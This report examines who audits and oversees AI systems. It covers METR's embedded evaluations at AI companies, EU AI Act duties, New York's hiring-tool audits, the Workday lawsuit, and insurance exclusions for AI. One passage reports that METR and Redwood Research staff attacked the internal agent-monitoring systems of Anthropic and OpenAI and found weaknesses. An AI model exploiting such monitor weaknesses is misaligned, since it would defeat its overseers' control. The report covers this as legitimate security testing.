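METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has the most varied published record of such work among these organisations. It once said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, because its early work on them was informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. METR has since gained more access.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from agents inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied entirely on a report written by Anthropic. METR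 then published a far deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning | METR noted any redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither |
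| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

For the November study, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

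Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same documents. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

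The arrangement allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator concerned only with protecting the relationship would probably have left that out.

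### Independence without a fee

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The lack of payment removes the direct conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. METR says it raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026.

METR still depends on Anthropic for access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, too few staff, and close social ties to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees,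 and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

After Gyges wrote this, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic, which is evidence that METR can be at least some meaningful check. The point about authority still stands. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, an AI company that has only made a promise can decline to invite the evaluator back after an unwelcome report.

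Funding from donors can also raise suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. People may suspect evaluators of going easy on companies that pay them, or of being too hard on companies when the money comes from donors with strong views on AI. A fund that had several kinds of contributor and assigned evaluators without asking the company would answer both complaints better than either source alone.

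### Secrets, security and cost

AI companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible concern for a study of how the company speeds up its research. But a company could also use redactions to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers who see only the redacted version can't tell why something was removed.

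Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. They suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Boards, and in some cases regulators, could read the full report, while the public would get a shorter one. This would help a regulator decide whether to act, but it would not satisfy Cotra, who thinks that safety standards can't develop while everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine.

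Outsiders can also become a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and spent a substantial amount of its credit on publicly available models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. GovAI argues that embedded evaluators can work under stronger security controls than outsiders usually do. Evaluators who read documents on the company's own computers need to keep fewer copies elsewhere. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had given METR's researchers this kind of access.

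The amount of work an outside audit takes depends greatly on the question, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford any of the audits described here. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, besides the time Anthropic's staff spent on interviews and redactions. Narrower tests take much less work. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In a similar test at OpenAI, two people, one from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses in three weeks.

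Smaller companies have a stronger case. The UK government notes that certification under an international scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average, and that many firms didn't take part because of the cost. An audit of the insurer's claims agent should be much simpler. Deciding 2,000 claims again at six minutes each would take 200 hours and cost £20,000 at an assumed £100 an hour.

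If half of the agent's 200 monthly errors were wrongful payments averaging £900, they would cost the insurer £90,000 a month. An audit that helped prevent a quarter of these payments would pay for itself within the first month. The other half would be wrongful refusals, which save the insurer money unless customers complain. An audit that uncovered those would cost the insurer both the audit fee and the claims, so the insurer has much less reason to commission one unless required to.

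## What do laws require, and what happened when one required independent audits?

Few laws would require the insurer to commission such an audit. The European Union's AI Act lets most companies assess their own systems. New York City, however, required independent audits of software that screens job applicants, and researchers have studied what employers published as a result.

The insurer's claims agent probably falls outside both laws. The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, education and credit. Among insurance uses, VDE, a German technology association, mentions only risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. Both laws do cover hiring, so suppose the insurer has offices in Dublin and New York and uses a platform company's AI tool to rank applicants for claims-handler jobs.

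### How the AI Act divides the work

The Act gives some duties to the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and others to the deployer. The provider of the hiring tool would be the platform company, even if another developer trained the model. The right-hand column of the table is an inference, since the Act doesn't specify suppliers.

| Duty | Who has it | Suppliers it favours |
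|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider | Platform companies and developers that already have logging in their products |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider, which can leave some measures to the deployer | The same companies, plus sellers of review software where the provider leaves a gap |
| Assign overseers and keep logs (Article 26) | Deployer | Its own staff, outsourced reviewers, trainers, and firms that store records |
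| Assess the system before sale (Article 43) | Provider, usually alone | The provider's compliance staff, and the consultants and governance platforms they use |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article specifies their contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring tool has much more freedom to decide what the insurer can look up later.

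Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The platform company could add a review checkpoint before each rejection email, or instruct the insurer to have a recruiter read every rejected application. Either way, the recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, override it and stop it.

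The product must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests awareness may not be enough, but Article 14 sets no minimum for the errors overseers must catch. The law is stricter for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

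The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to supply people to oversee the system, and they must have competence, training, authority and support. An outside reviewer paid $5 an hour could be competent, but the insurer would also have to let that reviewer overrule its hiring software, which it may be reluctant to do.

Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If the insurer had built its hiring tool as a workspace agent in ChatGPT, it would need to download the logs, because OpenAI keeps them for only 30 days. This creates some demand for outside storage. But the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a deployer whose platform doesn't share the logs might have nothing to retain.

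The insurer may not need a new governance platform to meet its duty to monitor the tool, because financial institutions can meet that duty by following the internal governance rules already required by EU financial law. Their existing compliance departments and software suppliers therefore have a head start over firms that specialise in AI.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of hiring tools and most other stand-alone high-risk systems assess their systems themselves, without a "notified body", an outside organisation officially approved to assess products. The provider of a biometric system can choose either method if it has fully applied the agreed technical standards. If it hasn't, or if no standards exist, it must use a notified body. For AI built into products such as medical devices, existing product laws determine the procedure.

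The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and similar systems, but it must consider whether the assessors, called notified bodies, have enough capacity. They have little reason to build that capacity before the law requires these assessments, so the shortage could perpetuate itself.

### Why the duties now start later

These duties were to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley puts the delays at 16 and 12 months, respectively.

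The amendment gives practical reasons for the delay. The bodies that write technical standards were behind schedule, as were governments that had to set up national authorities. Starting on time could have raised costs sharply. For example, the platform company could have built logs and a stop button, then learned a year later that the finished standard required something else.

The delay may also reduce the work for outside assessors after 2027. Without finished standards, providers of biometric systems would have had to use a notified body. If the standards are ready by December 2027, providers that apply them in full can assess their own systems.

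For AI inside products, the amendment helps established testing organisations. Bodies already approved under certain product laws can, under some conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They know medical devices or lifts well and already have the manufacturers as customers, so a new firm specialising in AI would find it hard to displace them. The 18 months end about half a year before the product duties begin, and the established bodies can apply for full approval in the meantime.

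Many older systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties apply to a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 only after a substantial modification. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If the platform company sold its first copy of the hiring tool in November 2027, the insurer could buy an identical one in 2029 that had never met the new requirements. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early, although few AI products stay unchanged for two years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without a substantial modification.

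The amendment makes waiting more attractive to buyers. By waiting, the insurer saves more than a year of subscription fees and avoids the risk of buying record-keeping software that doesn't keep the records the standards require. Cooley, which sells legal advice on the subject, tells companies to keep preparing. That is sensible for a company that needs two years to find all its AI systems, but it isn't evidence of how many buyers have kept spending. Buyers still have other reasons to buy, such as the fear of being sued.

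The amendment weakened a duty already in force. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Firms that sell general AI courses therefore have a weaker legal argument to offer customers, though the people who oversee high-risk systems will still have to be competent.

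### New York's experiment with compulsory audits

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, usually called Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 after two delays. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Auditing Work* as the first law to create a system of independent audits for commercial AI. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day.

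The employer has this duty even if it bought the tool, partly because the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that the auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the companies that did. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before Duflo and colleagues changed the system.

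The main measure is the impact ratio, the same comparison of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.3 could keep using it under this law after publishing the result, though the employer might face a case under federal discrimination law. The city relied on publicity to discourage the use of biased tools, expecting applicants to avoid employers that used them and employers to demand better ones.

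Employers also have a lot of influence over whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the insurer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and each of two interviews 30%, it needs an audit, but it wouldn't need one if it weighted all three equally, even though the software and any bias in it would be the same.

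### What 391 employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports the results of a study in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each site.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
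| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The researchers drew the sample mainly from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates or offered many internships, so it doesn't represent all of the city's employers. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have published the audit on a page the students didn't find. Less innocently, it might never have heard of the law or might have decided to keep a completed audit private. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" and don't estimate how many employers broke the law.

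They also asked the employers directly. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so the law had removed a potential customer for auditors.

The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

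Selective publication could explain the difference. Suppose 60 of 100 employers have ratios above 0.8 and 40 have ratios below. If all 60 publish their audits but only two of the other 40 do, the public sees 62 audits, and 97% of them show ratios above 0.8.

Employers with bad results have a financial reason not to publish them. At one violation a day, the largest fine is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers reasoned this way. They found one employer that had removed its audit before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, but that employer may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool.

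### Who did the audits, and how they differed

Several kinds of firm got work from the law. Holistic AI audited a tool for the property company Lendlease, and DCI Consulting sells audits under the law alongside other employment advice. Management consultancies that offered AI audits under other laws, such as the EU's rules for large online platforms, were not doing audits under this one in 2023.

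Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. They identified four auditor roles, each offering different services. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that made the tools. An auditor of the insurer's hiring tool might need records that Local Law 144 does not require the platform company to provide. Some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had lobbied the city over its rules, but the auditors had no obvious reason to exaggerate their difficulties.

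Even two auditors with the same data could run different audits. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. If the insurer's recruiters often overrule the ranking, those two audits could give quite different ratios. The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and how to interpret the evidence.

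Under the method in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, the employer or supplier analyses the tool's effects, and the auditor checks that analysis against set criteria. The auditor also examines how the organisation manages the risk of bias, which the law doesn't require. This could reveal a problem that a ratio wouldn't show, such as nobody being responsible for fixing a biased tool. But this method makes the auditor depend more on the client's own calculations.

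Other suppliers have automated the work. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their firm, Eticas, built to carry out the tests in Local Law 144. Software can easily divide one selection rate by another, but it can't make the underlying data reliable, and they list data reliability among the problems they met.

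For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The search took hundreds of hours because the city has no central collection. The reports were documents, slides or web pages, and employers sometimes posted a new audit at the old one's web address, erasing the tool's results from the year before.

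Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others can check the analysis. The researchers found that many audits lacked information about applicants' sex or race, and that including the applicants with missing data could often push a tool below the four-fifths threshold. An invented example for the insurer shows how this could happen.

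| Applicants | Number | Advanced by the tool | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who stated their sex | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Women who stated their sex | 400 | 168 | 42% |
| Men who didn't | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Women who didn't | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The auditor can use only the first two rows and reports a ratio of 0.84. Across all 1,000 applicants, the tool advances 50% of the men and 35.6% of the women, a ratio of 0.71. The last row is deliberately extreme, but readers of the published audit could not rule it out.

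Auditors could also leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, which mostly affected Indigenous applicants. Holistic AI's audit for Lendlease gave no ratios by race.

The required measure can also miss the decision that matters to applicants. For a tool that produces scores, auditors compare how often each group scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the insurer and 50 of each score above it, so the ratio is a perfect 1.0. The insurer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men. The ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the auditors don't have to report it.

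Employers can also pool their data with that of others using the same tool, which helps a small employer with too few applicants for a meaningful test. But if the insurer added 200 applicants to a pool of 50,000, the published ratio would barely reflect its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues criticise unclear pooling and the use of "test data" in place of records of real applicants.

### What the city checked

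New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

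Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had published the results. They write for DCI, which benefits if employers fear stricter enforcement. The 17 are also only potential violations, and several could involve the same company. Still, a few borderline cases can't explain the gap between one and 17. The department hadn't used its own formal procedure or asked the city's technology office for help.

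All 32 companies in the check came from lists of employers known to have published an audit. The check therefore also missed the employers that most needed checking, such as any that had used a biased tool and published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to know how much weight an employer gave to a tool's score. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited its limited resources. Because most test calls never reached the department, the small number of complaints it received is weak evidence that violations were not widespread.

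The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate why it received so few complaints. An employer that has published a poor audit may therefore face more questions than before, while one that has published nothing still faces little risk of enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) required a study of how these tools affect employees.

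Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight an employer says it gives the result. They also want audits published in a standard format in one public collection, and say that an improved law could set a minimum ratio. The AI Act comes closer to the first recommendation because it classes hiring tools as high-risk according to their purpose. A provider can claim an exemption, such as for a tool that does only a narrow procedural task, but Cooley notes that the provider must still register the tool in an EU database. Regulators then know which companies have claimed to be exempt. The Act doesn't require an outsider to test the tool, though, so the insurer's Dublin office could rely on the provider's own assessment while its New York office paid for an independent audit of the same software.

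### Duties in other American states

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, according to the National Law Review (2026). To give accurate notices, an employer needs to know which of its departments use AI and for what. It may therefore want to keep a register, and perhaps buy a governance platform, but a spreadsheet would be enough for a company with three AI tools of this kind.

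Since November 2023, Colorado has had rules against algorithmic bias in insurance. They bear more directly on an insurer's main business than any hiring law does, but as Groves and colleagues point out, they don't require an independent audit. An insurer there has a reason to test its systems and keep the results, but its own staff can do the testing.

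## How do lawsuits, contracts and insurance affect who buys these tools?

Where no law requires an audit or a human check, the insurer's decision to pay for one depends largely on how much the AI agent's mistakes cost it. Lawsuits, contracts and insurance can shift that cost to the insurer's suppliers, its customers or other insurance companies, which gives them more reason to buy oversight tools and the insurer less.

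### When review pays for itself

Suppose the insurer runs the same agent on 10,000 American claims a month, and each wrong decision does $500 of harm. Reviewers who catch 120 of the 200 errors prevent $60,000 of harm. Their 500 hours cost $20,000 at $40 an hour. The review is worth doing overall, but the insurer gains only if it would otherwise have paid for more than a third of that $60,000.

| Who pays for the harm | Insurer's saving from review | Platform company's saving | Who would pay $20,000 for review |
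|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer, all of it | $60,000 | $0 | The insurer |
| Insurer 25%, platform company 75% | $15,000 | $45,000 | The platform company |
| Insurer 30%, platform company 30%, customers 40% | $18,000 | $18,000 | Neither alone |
| Customers, all of it | $0 | $0 | Neither |

Splitting liability can therefore leave neither company with enough reason to buy the tool, even when it would save them a combined $36,000. They could agree to share the cost, but each would have to trust the other's estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

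The platform company would also buy different things, because it can't easily staff a claims desk but can repair its software once for every customer. Suppose a $200,000 repair halves the errors at 100 insurers like this one, preventing $5 million of harm a month. The platform company would recover the money within a month if it bore 4% of the harm. A single insurer bearing all of its own harm would need four months to recover the same amount.

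The insurer has less financial reason to correct wrongful refusals, because each correction means paying the customer the $500 it owed. Suppose one in five wrongly refused customers complains. Each correction costs $500 plus about $167 of reviewers' time, so the insurer saves money only if the average complaint would have cost it more than about $3,300, including any damages, fines and lost business. If customers who complain get only their $500, the insurer saves money by leaving the mistakes uncorrected.

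### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing how much liability a platform company bears for harm. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argues that Workday was such an agent.

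| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but allowed claims that the tools had unequal effects, because Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent |
| May 2025 | Gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together |
| July 2025 | Included AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024 |
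| March 2026 | Held that job applicants can bring this kind of age claim, but dismissed some California claims and one disability claim, with permission to amend them |
| May 2026 | Refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data or its own bias tests |
| June 2026 | Let most of the amended claims go ahead |

None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate or whether Workday is liable. In 2024 the court accepted only that the agent theory was plausible if Mobley's account was true. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Workday asked the court in November 2026 to split the age case into individual suits. Workday's software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period, but applicants have to join the case, and Mills puts the group at about 15,000 people. The next hearing is on 9 March 2027.

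Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would help against a claim of intentional discrimination, but a tool can still affect groups unequally by using other information. The applicants allege, for example, that Workday's software may penalise gaps in employment, which illness often causes.

Workday also argues that the age law lets employees, but not applicants, sue over unequal effects, and two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have read the law that way. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, and in March Workday asked to appeal the point early. The company also relies on an older ruling that individual supervisors aren't personally liable for discrimination, but Lin considered that ruling a protection for people with limited means, which doesn't fit a large software company.

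The hardest objection is that an agent normally works under its client's direction, yet employers can't see Workday's scoring rules or supervise them as they run. Chang, who favours holding such companies liable, answers that employers can switch features off, override a result or cancel the contract. The power to cancel is weak evidence of control, since customers have it with almost any supplier, but the power to override individual results is better evidence.

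Lin explained that a software maker isn't an employer's agent when the employer uses its spreadsheet software to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the age case likewise excludes applicants whom an employer screened only by its own criteria. The insurer's New York office would therefore need a record of which AI features it had switched on and which rules it had written itself.

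The boundary is less clear when software recommends and a recruiter decides. Chang argues that a recommendation recruiters almost never override carries the same weight as an automatic rejection. If Chang is right, a platform company could lower its risk by selling a review step that recruiters actually use and recording how often they disagree with the software. As with the claims handlers, though, a low rate of disagreement could mean that the recommendations are good.

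The ruling on bias tests gives employers a more direct reason to buy. It lets Workday keep its tests of one tool confidential because Workday's lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom, whose consultancy advertises an "AI Auditor", concludes that an employer can't rely on its supplier's tests to defend its own decisions. That conclusion follows from the ruling, though it also serves Strydom's business. The insurer would need its own test, which an outside firm could supply.

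Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, expects employers to remain targets of lawsuits even if Workday is held liable, and advises them to list where they use AI and consider regular tests for unequal effects. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software ranks candidates for recruiters to consider, under laws on consumer reports such as credit checks. If they succeed, a company could owe duties to the people its software scores even if it isn't an employer's agent.

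### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless.

Suppose one of the insurer's customers buys a smart valve that uses AI to detect leaks and shut off the water. The software misses a leak, and the water ruins the customer's carpet. The customer can sue the valve's maker, and also the company that supplied the faulty software if the maker built it into the valve. Once the customer has shown enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company being sued to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.

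The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a case is so technical that the customer would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, showing that one was likely can be enough. A reliable log of what the valve detected would be a good way for the company to rebut any of these presumptions.

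The directive covers injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so it would not compensate a job applicant whom a hiring tool ranked unfairly or a customer whose insurance claim the agent wrongly refused. It will therefore give makers of physical products and medical software more reason to buy record-keeping tools than it gives companies that automate office decisions.

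Even there the effect may be small. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the reform keeps the limits that made the 1985 directive largely ineffective. That directive produced few cases. The EU had planned a separate directive on AI liability but formally withdrew it in July 2025, which leaves many other claims to each member country's laws.

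### What developers' contracts promise

Contracts tend to shift liability from the developer towards the deployer. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and the terms of Anthropic and other model developers are comparable. CSIS also cites the insurance broker Gallagher Re, which finds that such contracts typically don't guarantee the product's performance. An insurer whose AI agent misreads policies might therefore recover nothing from the developer.

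Suppose the insurer pays the developer 50 cents a claim, or $60,000 a year, and the agent's 200 monthly errors do $1.2 million of harm a year. Even if the developer were fully at fault, it would owe the insurer at most $60,000, or 5% of the harm. Once it owed that much, preventing another error would save it nothing under the contract.

Developers offer more protection on copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google (for its Vertex AI service) promise to cover customers against claims that AI output infringed someone's intellectual property. CSIS points out that these promises don't extend to discrimination, defamation, injury or fines. An insurer would therefore have some protection if it used AI to write its advertisements, but it would have to rely on its own checks when using AI to refuse claims or rank applicants.

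A big customer may negotiate better terms. Workday already agrees to indemnities (promises to cover certain losses) with many of its customers. But CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few developers to choose from. A right to audit the product may be easier to negotiate than a higher liability limit, but it is useful only if the customer pays somebody to carry out the audit.

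A contract's limit on liability binds only the companies that signed it. Mobley never agreed to Workday's terms with employers, so they can't limit what he could win from Workday. The Product Liability Directive goes further and bars companies from using any contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Lawsuits by people outside the contract can therefore give a supplier a reason to improve its product that its customer contracts don't provide.

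### What liability insurance does to the calculation

The home insurer buys liability cover from other insurance companies, whose underwriters decide which risks to accept and at what price. If the home insurer had to pay for all the harm its agent does, but its policy reimbursed 80%, human review would save it only $12,000 of the $60,000 in harm it prevents. Review costs $20,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to continue it.

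The review would save the underwriter $48,000, so the underwriter could cut the premium by $10,000 a month for customers who review claims. The insurer would then gain $22,000 from spending $20,000 on review. This works only if the underwriter can tell whether the review is careful, because a discount for customers whose handlers approve claims unread would cost it $10,000 and save it nothing.

In a 2025 survey by an association of firms in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, quoted by CSIS, underwriters said they collected little data on how customers used AI. They also have little idea what a typical loss looks like. An Air Canada chatbot's mistake cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A fault in one widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once.

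Some insurance companies have responded by excluding AI from their policies. The company using the AI then bears the whole loss, which makes review worth paying for again. CSIS fears that companies will use less AI instead, and some might. A small company might also keep using AI without insurance and go bankrupt after a big mistake, leaving the people it harmed without compensation.

### The exclusions available since January 2026

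Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard insurance wording for the American market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by outsiders. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives their start date as January 2026.

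| Form | What it removes if generative AI caused the harm |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Cover for personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

These forms would matter little for the insurer's claims agent, because a wrongly refused claim usually causes a financial loss, which falls under professional liability cover. Claims over a biased hiring tool fall under employment cover. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes exclusions spreading through those policies too, with different wording in each, so a company could hold four policies and find that none covers a particular AI mistake.

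Some of that wording is very broad. The insurance company W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's accusation might be enough to remove cover. Dubose and Van Houten (2026) warn in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* of wording that reaches any claim "in any way involving" generative AI. If the insurer's recruiter made a biased choice from a list that AI had only summarised, the insurer might have to dispute cover with its own underwriter while defending the applicant's lawsuit. A careful human check could help the insurer win the lawsuit, but under such wording it would not restore the cover.

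It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance companies that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, but one of them, AIG, said it had no current plans to use its own. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). A co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells AI cover to companies that lose theirs. Buyers may also be able to negotiate the exclusions, as Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) argues.

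### Where the 80% figure comes from

US state regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI damage from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The figure comes from a report in The Information, a technology news site, on 23 April 2026, and other articles about these exclusions often repeat it with less detail.

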